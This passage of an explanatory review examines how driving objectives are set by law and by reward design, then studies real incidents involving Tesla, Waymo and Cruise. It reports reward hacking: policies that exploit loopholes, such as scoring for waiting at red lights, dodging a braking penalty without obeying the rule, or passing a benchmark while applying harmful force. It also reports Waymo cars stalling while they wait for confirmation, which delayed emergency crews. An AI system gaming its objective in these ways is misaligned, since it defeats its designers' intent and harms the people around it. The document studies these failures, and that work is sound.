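A translation that is wrong in a quarter of cases is useful as a first draft if someone who knows the law checks it. Zin and colleagues also still see a role for experts in validating the results. Similarly, the motorway work by Maierhofer and colleagues includes a precise restatement in ordinary language that lawyers can check without reading the formula.

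A correct formula affects how the car drives only if the car's software uses it. In *No More Traffic Tickets*, Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) write that developers typically scatter traffic rules across different parts of the software, where they remain implicit. They argue for stating the rules explicitly in one place and using formal methods to ensure that the car obeys them.

### What do lawmakers ask for?

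Legislators could publish formal rules themselves, but they have mostly set standards for the result or required cars to obey the existing traffic code.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles, designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to improve road safety overall. In 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the principles should contain and set the second half of 2027 as its target for implementing the Act in full. Under the Act, a vehicle travels legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, which is closer to a limit on an average than to a hard constraint.

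The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires the system both to obey the traffic rules of the country it is in and to avoid causing any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To help decide what is preventable, the regulation includes a model of a competent driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and then brakes at up to about 7.6 m/s². A collision that this driver would have avoided counts as preventable. A broader regulation on automated driving systems, which a UN working party approved in draft in January 2026, relies more on a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough.

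In the United States, federal safety standards have traditionally covered equipment such as brakes and lights, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The federal road safety agency can order a recall if a defect, including one in the driving software, creates an unreasonable risk to safety. The states set traffic rules. California's rules for driverless cars have required manufacturers to certify that their vehicles are designed to obey the state's vehicle code, except where breaking it is necessary to make people safer. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, police can send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

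An outcome standard and a list of rules can give different results for the stopped van. A careful and competent driver would probably wait a moment, check for oncoming traffic and cross the line, so CROSS could meet the British standard. Under a list of rules, CROSS is a violation unless an exception covers it. California's exception might not cover it, because waiting behind the van is safe.

A computer can apply the list to a single trajectory while the car is moving. An outcome standard, such as being as safe as a careful and competent driver, requires a comparison over a very large number of kilometres, so a single manoeuvre can't show whether a car meets it. A manufacturer that has to meet such a standard therefore still needs formulas for the planner, and has to choose the distances and times that the law leaves open.

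## Who writes the objectives, and how well do they do it?

Lawmakers leave many of the numbers in a driving objective open, so engineers and researchers choose them. Knox and colleagues list many others with a stake in the choice: passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, research funders, pedestrians, cyclists and people who live near the road. How much each group should count may differ between regions, and even for the same car in different settings, so one reward function may not be enough. Knox and colleagues looked for research on how to measure whether a reward function serves these groups but found none. In practice, designers train a policy, watch it drive and decide for themselves whether the reward needs changing.

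### Write, train, watch, adjust

The designer chooses the terms and some starting weights, trains a policy and watches what it does. If the car brakes too late, the designer raises a penalty or adds a term and trains again, repeating this until the driving looks good enough. In the review by Knox and colleagues, all eight author teams that described their process had worked this way. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92 per cent had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

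*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) describes a typical revision of a reward function. Its policy controls only the speed of a car on a simulated city road. The first version of the reward penalised the car if it failed to brake within a set distance of a red light or an occupied pedestrian crossing. When the distance was long, the car stopped too early, and when it was shorter, the car learned to avoid the penalty without obeying the rule. The researchers then replaced the distances with an imaginary stationary vehicle, placed at the stop line whenever the light was yellow or red or a pedestrian was crossing. The reward's terms for following another vehicle now made the car stop in the right place.

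Watching the car is a good way to find faults, but it can lead a designer to change the wrong thing. For example, if the designer lowers the crash penalty to help the policy learn, the penalty is set to suit the training algorithm and no longer reflects how bad a crash is. Knox and colleagues advise designers to use what they observe only to improve how the reward measures outcomes, or to adjust shaping terms kept separate from the reward.

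### What trial and error does to a reward

Booth and colleagues tested the effects of this practice on a small artificial task, not on driving. In the task, called Hungry Thirsty, an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to be fed for as many of the 200 steps as possible. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

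The researchers let each number take one of nine values and removed the combinations that were obviously wrong, which left 5,196 reward functions. They then trained agents on these rewards with different settings, such as the learning rate or how much later rewards count, and compared how well the agents did at the real task. Some rewards that worked well with one setting worked badly with another. In many of the experiments, the ranking of rewards under one setting was almost unrelated to their ranking under another.

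A designer who tries ten rewards and keeps the best may have found the one that suits a particular algorithm. Jaeger and colleagues found a similar effect in driving when they compared two rewards. Roach did better with small training batches and CaRL with large ones. This dependence also makes research results harder to trust. If a team tunes its reward with a new component in place and then removes the component, performance may drop only because the reward no longer fits the algorithm.

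In the second part of the work, 30 experts each chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for Hungry Thirsty, and tried to train the best agent they could. Sixty-eight per cent of them overfitted the reward to their own algorithm or settings. More seriously, 53 per cent wrote a reward whose best policy did not perform the task they had in mind.

The experts tended to use the reward to mark how good each situation was, but the algorithm adds the marks up. Suppose an expert gives 1 point for being fed and not thirsty, 0.9 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for anything else. Each mark looks reasonable, but an agent that stays beside the water and drinks whenever it gets thirsty earns about 0.8 points per step without ever eating, more than it would earn by walking back and forth between food and water. The same mistake caused the Roach reward's loophole at traffic lights, where every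 moment of waiting at red added to the score.

Engineers may specify a car's objectives more carefully than these experts did for a grid. But a driving reward has far more than four numbers, and nobody can list every possible situation to check it against.

### Designing for one scene at a time

Changing a weight to fix a car's behaviour in one place often makes it worse in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) addresses this problem by letting the designer write a separate reward for each training environment and using an algorithm to combine them.

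In the stopped-van example, the car crosses the line for any W, the weight on collision risk, between about 33,000 and 300,000. We assume the designer wants it to cross. Suppose that at another obstacle, on a narrower road, the car behaves well only if W is between 150,000 and 1 million. A designer who works on the two scenes separately might pick 50,000 for the van and 500,000 for the narrow road, but neither value works in both. If the designer works on both scenes at once, W has to be between 150,000 and 300,000.

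The algorithm does not average the two numbers. It treats each one as evidence of what the designer wanted the car to do in that scene, and assumes that

P(weights the designer chose | true weights) ∝ exp(β · score of the resulting behaviour under the true weights)

where β says how skilled the designer is. It then multiplies the probabilities from all the scenes. True weights that make the car's behaviour good in both places come out as the most likely, which here means a W between 150,000 and 300,000. The robot plans with the average of the resulting distribution.

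Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people on a grid world and 60 on a simulated robot arm, which had to move around a table without coming too close to a person or a vase. Participants set the weights with sliders. Designing a separate reward for each environment took 51 per cent less time on average than designing one reward for all of them, and the resulting behaviour fell short of the best possible by 70 per cent less in new environments.

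The advantage was clearest when each scene contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain, and the two methods did about equally well when every scene contained all five. The time saving was significant with five scenes, but not with three, seven or nine. Participants saw the correct path and only had to find weights that produced it, whereas someone designing a reward for a car also has to decide what the correct path is. The researchers think the method could help with self-driving cars, which rarely encounter every kind of weather, road and traffic in one scene, but they did not test it on driving.

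### Finding the scene where the reward fails

Somebody still has to choose the scenes, a task that *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) assigns to an algorithm. The algorithm keeps a range of rewards that fit the designer's decisions so far, and proposes the scene in which the next decision should narrow that range the most.

At the van, for example, the car crosses the line whether W is 50,000 or 250,000, so that scene doesn't help in choosing between the two weights. If a bend doubled the risk of crossing, the car would still cross with the lower weight but would wait with the higher one. Showing the designer the scene with the bend would reveal which weight is closer to what they want.

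In the study's simplified driving task, a car had to merge into the leftmost lane among traffic cones and other cars moving at constant speed. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution set the weights on six terms: speed, control effort, position in the lane, closeness to other cars, closeness to obstacles and leaving the road. They revised their rewards over four rounds, with the next scene chosen by the algorithm, by a ranking of how close the obstacles and other vehicles were, or at random. Rewards designed with the algorithm's scenes led to the fewest violations in new scenes, based on seven tests for faults such as collisions, leaving the road and stopping.

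Crowded scenes were less useful than one might expect, because they tended to resemble one another and the experts' earlier rewards already handled them. In one of the revealing scenes, the car crashed on a road with only two other cars.

Some of the scenes that the experts rated as the clearest failures passed all seven tests. In three of them, the car narrowly avoided a collision. He and Dragan point out that tailgating would pass the tests too. A team that searches only for collisions and other listed faults, a practice they describe as common in industry, would miss such behaviour. Their own method needs a person to look at each scene it proposes, and it can propose only scenes that the simulator can produce.

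### Scoring a reward against a person's choices

All these methods require the designer to watch a car or robot move under each new set of weights. It is quicker to collect a person's choices between pairs of trajectories once, and then check whether a reward agrees with them. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient does this with a single number:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the reward's ranking and the person's, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

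Suppose a person prefers CROSS to WAIT and WAIT to SQUEEZE. That makes three pairs, with no ties.

| W | Order under the reward | Pairs that agree | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | SQUEEZE, CROSS, WAIT | 1 of 3 | −0.33 |
| 100,000 | CROSS, WAIT, SQUEEZE | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | WAIT, CROSS, SQUEEZE | 2 of 3 | 0.33 |

The designer can calculate these values without training anything. But every W between 60,000 and 300,000 gets a perfect score, so the designer needs more pairs to choose among them using the coefficient.

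*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the coefficient helps designers. Eleven practitioners with advanced degrees set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs with the preferred clip marked. All eleven saw how their weights scored each clip, and six of them also saw the coefficient.

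Agents trained on rewards from the group with the coefficient landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time on average, compared with 20 per cent for the other group. Participants with the coefficient also reported a workload about 30 per cent lower. The groups were very small and results varied widely within each, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Agents trained on the game's own reward landed on the pad every time. Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it.

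### Learning the weights from people

If the choices are already available, an algorithm can set the weights. It can also learn from demonstrations by looking for weights under which the demonstrated driving scores better than the alternatives, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. If a driver crosses the line at the van, and the weights on progress and the line are already known, W must be between about 33,000 and 300,000. If the driver also says that waiting is better than squeezing past, W must be above 60,000. This comparison adds information because the driver took neither of those options.

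People are not perfectly consistent, so most methods that learn from comparisons use probabilities. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(person prefers trajectory 1) = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the two scores. With W at 100,000, CROSS scores 2 and WAIT scores 0, so the model expects a person to choose CROSS 88 per cent of the time. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Doubling all the weights would leave the ranking unchanged but raise this figure to 98 per cent, so here the overall size of the weights represents how consistent the person is.

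#### Three driving styles in a racing game

Muslimani and colleagues applied this to Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing simulator. They compared the usual method with their own, Soft-TAC, which adjusts the weights to maximise a smooth version of the alignment coefficient. For fast driving, they recorded 56 solo drives by the game's built-in drivers and formed 1,429 pairs, preferring the drive with the shorter lap time in each. The algorithms learned only the weight on progress along the track and left the other weights unchanged. They then trained new policies on each reward, and these policies drove all 552 cars in the game.

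| Reward | Weight on progress | Average lap | Cars that did not complete a lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 1.0 | 276.0 s | 5.0 |
| Usual method | 0.5 | 277.7 s | 11.0 |
| Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 s | 1.2 |

The usual method produced a slower car even though it learned from pairs that favoured speed. A pair adds more to the error the further the method's prediction is from the recorded choice. Some of the pairs did not fit any weight on progress, so they pulled the weight down until they balanced the others. Soft-TAC limits how much any one pair can add to the error, so the remaining pairs decided the result.

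For aggressive and timid driving, the researchers formed 118 pairs of drives from races against other cars. They ordered the drives by signs of aggression such as collisions, leaving the track and attempts to overtake. For aggressive driving, Soft-TAC raised the overtaking weight from 0.5 to 2.7 and cut the collision penalty from 0.5 to nearly zero. For timid driving, it cut the overtaking weight to zero and raised the collision penalty to 2.4.

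The timid cars had fewer collisions and finished further back than cars with the existing reward. The aggressive cars collided and left the track more often, but they did not attempt significantly more overtakes or finish significantly higher. The algorithm had learned the behaviour the labels described, including the collisions, though a racing driver would presumably want aggression to gain places. Nobody outside the research team judged the driving, so the experiment shows that the method can reproduce a style someone has defined but doesn't show whether it can discover what passengers like.

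#### When a term is missing

Learning can only set weights for terms that somebody has already written down. In their Lunar Lander study, Muslimani and colleagues assume that the eight given terms are enough to describe the task. Their proof that Soft-TAC finds a reward that matches people's preferences also assumes that such a reward exists among the candidates.

Suppose the reward for the van has terms for progress, collision risk and time over the line, but none for frightening a person standing beside the van. Two passes can be equal on all three terms even if one goes much closer to that person. They then get the same score whatever the weights, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts an even split, however many comparisons it is fitted to, even if everybody prefers the wider pass.

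The missing term can also distort the weights on the others. Cars usually have to cross the line to leave more room, so people who like wide passes will appear to like crossing lines. The algorithm will reduce the penalty for crossing, and the car will cross more readily even where there is nobody to avoid.

Choices that no set of weights can explain may show that the objective is missing a term, or they may be mistakes. Soft-TAC deliberately gives these choices little influence, which makes it robust to careless labelling. But a designer who looks only at the learned weights could overlook a consistent preference that the terms don't cover. To find such a preference, someone has to look at the pairs that don't fit and work out what they have in common.

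Ratner and colleagues give the example of a designer who writes a reward in clear weather and forgets to tell the car to slow down on wet roads. An earlier method from the same group, inverse reward design, accounts for the fact that the designer never had to consider wet roads, so the car can drive cautiously on them. This works only if wetness is one of the quantities the reward can weigh. He and Dragan's algorithm lets the designer add a term later and reinterprets all the earlier decisions with that term included, but the designer still has to notice the problem and think of the term.

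### Language models as authors

Language models can suggest a reward's terms as well as its weights, because they write the reward as computer code. The process is still trial and error. The model receives a description of the task and a list of the quantities the simulator can measure, and writes one or more reward functions. A policy is trained on each, and the model then revises the best reward function based on how the policies performed.

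Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect*, built such a system for driving, OGR, from several copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One copy sets the goal for the next stage of training, others analyse the results so far, and others write the reward and choose the traffic in which the policy will practise. Each stage produces five candidates. Another copy scores video clips of the resulting driving, and a further one uses these scores and the success and collision rates to choose a winner. If the model proposes a quantity not on the list, a person decides whether to add it.

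The main test was overtaking on a multi-lane road in CARLA. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination in time without a collision, and each policy had 100 runs at each level of traffic.

| How the reward and practice traffic were chosen | Success in dense traffic |
|---|---|
| Expert wrote the reward | 62% |
| Experts designed the reward and the practice traffic | 77% |
| AutoReward: language model wrote the reward, first version | 48% |
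| AutoReward after five revisions | 70% |
| LearningFlow: language model designed both | 85% |
| OGR | 93% |

The first reward from AutoReward, an earlier system, matched the expert-written reward's success rate on an empty road but did worse in light, medium and dense traffic. After five revisions, it led by five points in light traffic, seven in medium and eight in dense. With 100 drives each, chance could produce the eight-point lead, though the revised reward also led at the other two traffic levels. This is the fairest comparison of rewards alone, because OGR also changes the practice traffic during training. Human experts gained 15 points by carefully ordering the traffic, without any language model, so OGR's 31-point lead over the expert-written reward does not measure how much better language models are at writing rewards.

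OGR also revises the reward several times during training. In Peng and colleagues' example from the start of training, the model puts little emphasis on collisions because the road is nearly empty. It rewards reaching the destination, making progress and driving smoothly. Later stages can change these priorities. The final policy results from several rewards, so an engineer cannot determine its trade-offs from any one of them.

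The published results of these comparisons are rates of success, collision and running out of time. The remaining 7 per cent of OGR's drives in dense traffic ended in collisions. People did not rate the driving, and these measures would not show whether the car tailgated or cut in on other drivers during a successful drive.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods for writing rewards for simulated robots, but does not cover driving. Some of the methods it describes choose the best reward by benchmark score, others by a model's judgment of images or video, and others by people's judgment. Six published methods performed similarly overall, and only four of 30 design choices clearly helped. Gains also shrank with each round of revision, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the models revising them mainly adjusted the weights.

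Two of the researchers then watched the robots. Their ratings of whether a robot had completed its task agreed well with the benchmark on simple manipulation tasks (a correlation of 0.78) but poorly on humanoid tasks (0.26). Nine of 67 humanoid policies earned at least 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found the movement unnatural in all nine. In another task, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Video does not show force, so a model that judges by video could miss this too. In some clips, the camera angle hid the result that the model was supposed to judge, and people discovered this only when they looked at the clips.

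The panel was small, with two raters who were also authors, but the failures they describe are obvious. Language models reduce the work of writing and revising a reward. But if a benchmark or another model is then used to choose the best version, any outcome it cannot measure is as easy to miss as when people wrote the reward.

### What passengers may set

Some choices in an objective are a matter of taste, and a designer could leave these to the person in the car. Tesla, for example, offers drivers a choice of speed profiles. Braoui and colleagues built a research version in which passengers can ask for fast driving, comfortable driving or a stop. They trained one policy for fast driving and another for comfortable driving, and both also learned to stop on request. A single policy that takes the objective's weights as an input, like Gigaflow's, could in principle do the same.

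| Term, scored once per second | Fast | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on keeping time to collision above 2 s | 2 | 2 |
| Weight on keeping a gap typical of human drivers | 3 | 1.5 |
| Weight on speed, as a share of the limit | 3 | 1.5 |
| Weight on squared jerk (penalty) | 0 | 1 |
| Breaking the rules at a light or crossing, or stopping for no reason | −10 | −10 |
| Exceeding the speed limit | −10 | −10 |
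| Collision | −50 | −50 |

The passenger's choice changes only the weights on the gap, speed and jerk. The penalties for collisions and for breaking traffic rules are the same in both modes. These penalties are open to criticism, because under this formula a car that stands still for six seconds without a reason loses 60 points, more than it would lose for a collision.

In 25 simulated drives per mode, neither the fast policy nor the comfortable one had a collision. Their average speeds were nearly the same, at 4.5 m/s and 4.4 m/s, but the fast policy followed the vehicle in front more closely, with an average gap of 3.0 seconds rather than 6.4 seconds. The choice of mode therefore also affects the people in the car ahead, who have no say in it.

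The stop command replaces the whole reward with a new one. The car gains 2 points for each second at a standstill, loses 50 if it holds its speed or accelerates, and gets 0 while it brakes. This reward includes no terms for collisions or traffic rules, so stopping in the middle of a junction scores as well as stopping just before it. The researchers intended the command for emergencies, but a passenger who feels unwell may also use it, and would be better off if the car first found a safe place to stop.

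Passengers give their commands in ordinary speech, and a language model sorts each request into one of the three. In a test with 33 requests, some of them indirect, it classified 32 correctly. It misclassified the other, a request to stop, as a request for a more comfortable ride. The system prompts passengers to confirm its interpretation before it acts, which lets them correct such a mistake but also delays an emergency stop.

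## What happens when the parts conflict on the road?

In simulation, a researcher can change one weight and watch what the car does, but on public roads outsiders usually see only the driving. If a car runs a red light, a video doesn't show whether the software gave the light too little weight or mistook it for green. Recall reports and regulatory filings are more useful because companies have to explain in them how the software works.

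### Tesla's rolling stops

At an American all-way stop, every driver has to come to a complete halt. Many slow to a crawl and roll through when nobody is around, which is one of the habits that led Gerdes and Thornton to treat traffic law as a cost. In October 2020, Tesla gave some users of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) a function that did the same. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, lists the conditions that all had to hold:

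- the function was on in the car's FSD settings
- the car was approaching an all-way stop
- its speed was below 5.6 mph (9 km/h)
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there
- it could see well enough on the approach
- every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph (48 km/h) or less

If any condition failed, the car stopped completely. This case is direct evidence that Tesla chose, as part of the objective, where progress could override the stop sign and by how much.

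The choice had some justification. At 5.6 mph, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² stops in under a metre, and after 15 months Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries. But the conditions about other road users depended on what the car had detected, and a full stop gives it more time to notice someone it missed on the approach.

Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided the day after the second meeting to recall 53,822 cars. Tesla could have lowered the speed or added conditions, but its update removed the function altogether.

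### Speed profiles

Early versions of FSD also let the driver set a maximum speed. In 2025, version 14 replaced that setting with five profiles, from Sloth to Mad Max. 凤凰网's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a profile determines the car's speed and how often it overtakes and changes lanes. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy indicated in August 2026 that the maximum speed setting would not return. He called it an "anti pattern", a programmers' term for a common but bad solution.

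Owners complain that the profiles change from one software update to the next. Some find Standard too fast, while others report that Mad Max sometimes drives below the limit. The driver remains responsible for any speeding ticket.

A driver can compare a maximum speed with a road sign, but a Tesla profile is more like the weights given to a conditioned policy such as Gigaflow's, because one setting can shift several trade-offs. Tesla has not published the numbers behind its profiles or explained how they handle the legal speed limit.

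Two recent complaints concern speed. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* that FSD exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones where a Belgian road safety group tested it around Brussels. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three links to videos, and the agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). Both complaints are consistent with an objective that tolerates speeding, but also with a car that missed a sign or did not know that the school zone was active.

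### The federal inquiry into red lights and wrong lanes

The same uncertainty applies to a much larger inquiry, which covers about 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 injuries. The most common complaints were that cars drove through red lights or entered oncoming lanes. In six of the reported crashes, a Tesla had entered a junction against a red light.

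Some details in NHTSA's account suggest that FSD ran red lights because it misread them, rather than because it valued progress too highly. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. If FSD valued progress too highly, one would expect violations wherever running a light saved time. At least some cars had stopped completely before they drove into the junction. Some drivers also alleged that the car failed to detect or display the correct state of the light.

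In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for data that could distinguish between the two explanations. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) calls for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, showing what the system perceived, whether that perception was correct, and what it planned to do. If the car recognised a red light and planned to cross anyway, the problem lies in its objective or in what it learned from that objective. If it mistook the light for green, changing the penalty for running red lights would not help.

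By then NHTSA had received 62 complaints and identified 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. Neither document mentions the speed profiles, although Reuters reported in October 2025 that the agency had contacted Tesla about Mad Max.

In January 2026, Tesla told NHTSA that it still had 8,313 records to check by hand and could process about 300 a day. Electrek (2026) reported that a second extension gave Tesla until 9 March to deliver crash data, including video. NHTSA has published no conclusion, so the inquiry suggests a possible fault in the objective but has not established one.

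### Waymo becomes more assertive

In 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo's robotaxis had begun to change lanes and move off more like impatient human drivers. Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, told the newspaper that the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive". Earlier versions had been so passive that they disrupted traffic, and the company needed to fix this to expand in busy cities.

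A cautious car can hold up traffic without breaking any law. If it yields to everyone at a busy junction, it may never get a turn. But an assertive car may make other road users brake or wait.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after what they described as an illegal U-turn, but they could not write a ticket because it had no driver. The incident is weak evidence that Waymo had put progress ahead of obeying traffic law, because the car could have misread the junction. Ludwick's statement is better evidence of a change in priorities, though it leaves open whether Waymo changed a weight, the training data or some other part of the system.

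### Waiting for an answer in a power cut

Waymo's account of a power cut in San Francisco describes the opposite problem, too much waiting, in much more detail. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for an answer.

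Avoiding wrongly entering a junction therefore took priority over keeping traffic moving. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the company introduced these checks early on "out of an abundance of caution".

A car that stops to wait for remote help causes little disruption if the answer comes within seconds. During the power cut, many cars needed answers at once. Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how many remote workers it has per car, but suppose, as an invented example, that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 30 arrive each minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 15 minutes. A rule that works for a single car can therefore fail when hundreds of cars follow it in the same area.

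Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But from about 5 pm, they sent far more requests for confirmation than usual, and answers took longer. Some cars stood still at dark junctions until help came. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car later drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals.

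#### What the waiting cost other people

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Firefighters at the burning substation had to spend time moving another Waymo out of the way, and a third blocked a fire unit on its way to a different fire.

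Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. SFMTA notes that staff were too busy to record every incident and that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

None of the people delayed could influence the car's choice. An ordinary progress term would not account for them either, since it measures how far the car itself gets. A term for obstruction would have to count the people behind the car and give much more weight to an ambulance than to a delivery van.

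Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden surges in requests. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives cars there more context, so they need fewer confirmations. These changes make long waits less likely, but none of the changes listed in the filing limits how long a car may stand in a junction if no answer comes.

That could matter in a worse emergency. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that a car could not receive remote help if a power cut took down wireless communications. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if each car plans as though it were alone.

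As a remedy, Smith wants the industry's standard to set minimum requirements for the "minimal risk condition", the engineering term for the state that an automated car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. He says a system that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably fall into a lower category of automation.

By July 2026, the problem extended well beyond one power cut. NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars that month, describing a clear pattern of interference with emergency crews. Cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters, driven into active emergency scenes, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and cones. The agency called the inability to handle such scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that these scenes were rare edge cases. The letter groups together different faults, though. Failing to recognise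 a flare is a perception problem, but a car that recognises an ambulance and still waits for permission to move has a problem of priorities.

### Cruise pulls over with a pedestrian underneath

A rule to clear the lane would have helped in San Francisco during the power cut, but two years earlier a car there had seriously injured someone as it moved to clear the lane. City officials had complained for months that stalled robotaxis, including those of General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, were blocking fire engines.

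On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but also hit her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

According to Cruise's recall report to NHTSA the following month, the car moved the second time because its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, which made it leave the traffic lane. Cruise acknowledged that the car should stay put after a collision like this one. The objective thus included both clearing the road and staying still, and the software's classification of the crash determined which applied.

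The immediate cause was therefore a perception error. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would have stopped to check. But the default was also a design choice, since a car could be designed to require more certainty before moving after a crash than before staying still.

Suppose the penalty is 1 point for blocking the lane and 1 million for dragging a person. The car should then pull over only if the chance that someone is under it is below one in a million. A car that treats its classification of the crash as certain never makes this comparison, so even the right penalties would not protect the person underneath.

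Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so they would stay still after such a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few road tests before release would be long enough to include one.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had withheld information about the pull-over. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

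### Germany's rules for unavoidable harm

The Cruise car could have avoided injuring the pedestrian a second time by staying still. Philosophers and lawyers have focused more on cases where every option hurts someone. In 2017, an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving, and several concern such cases.

The commission gave human life priority over property and animals. If a car can avoid injuring a person only by damaging property or harming an animal, it has to accept that harm. A rulebook can express this strict ranking directly.

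The commission did not extend the ranking to choices between one human life and another. It concluded that such choices depend too much on the particular situation for anyone to standardise them in advance. But it did set some limits:

- A car may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex or physical condition.
- Nobody may offset one victim against another.
- Programming that generally reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable.
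- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic may not sacrifice those who do not.

The second and third limits conflict. A planner that minimises expected injuries will sometimes accept a higher risk to one person to lower the risk to several others. The commission distinguished a general policy, chosen before anyone knows who will be in danger, from a decision to sacrifice identifiable people. This distinction is less clear for a computer planning in traffic, because it applies a general formula to the particular people its sensors have detected.

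Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving adopted part of this. A car's accident-avoidance system must give the highest priority to human life and must not weigh people by personal characteristics when it cannot avoid harming someone. The law gives no formula for distributing risk.

### Distributing risk with a cost function

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich proposed one in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). For every trajectory, their planner estimates the risk to each person or vehicle nearby:

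risk = probability of a collision × harm if it happens

The estimate of harm depends on quantities such as speed, mass and angle of impact, not on anyone's age or sex. The planner then combines five principles.

| Principle | What it does in the planner |
|---|---|
| Least overall risk | Penalises the total risk to everyone |
| Equal treatment | Penalises differences in risk between road users |
| Priority for the worst-off | Penalises the greatest harm that anyone could suffer |
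| Responsibility | Takes account of who created the risk |
| Maximum acceptable risk | Sets a limit on the risk that a trajectory may impose |

The planner combines the first four in a weighted sum with ordinary driving terms. The last acts more like a constraint, because the planner chooses a trajectory above the limit only if none stays within it.

The principles can conflict when the car passes the stopped van. Suppose a worker is standing beside the van and the car is going to cross the line. Moving further from the worker brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. The table gives invented risks, in millionths, and for simplicity leaves out risks to people in the oncoming cars.

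| Distance from the worker | Risk to the worker | Risk to the passenger | Average risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 1.5 m | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 2.0 m | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

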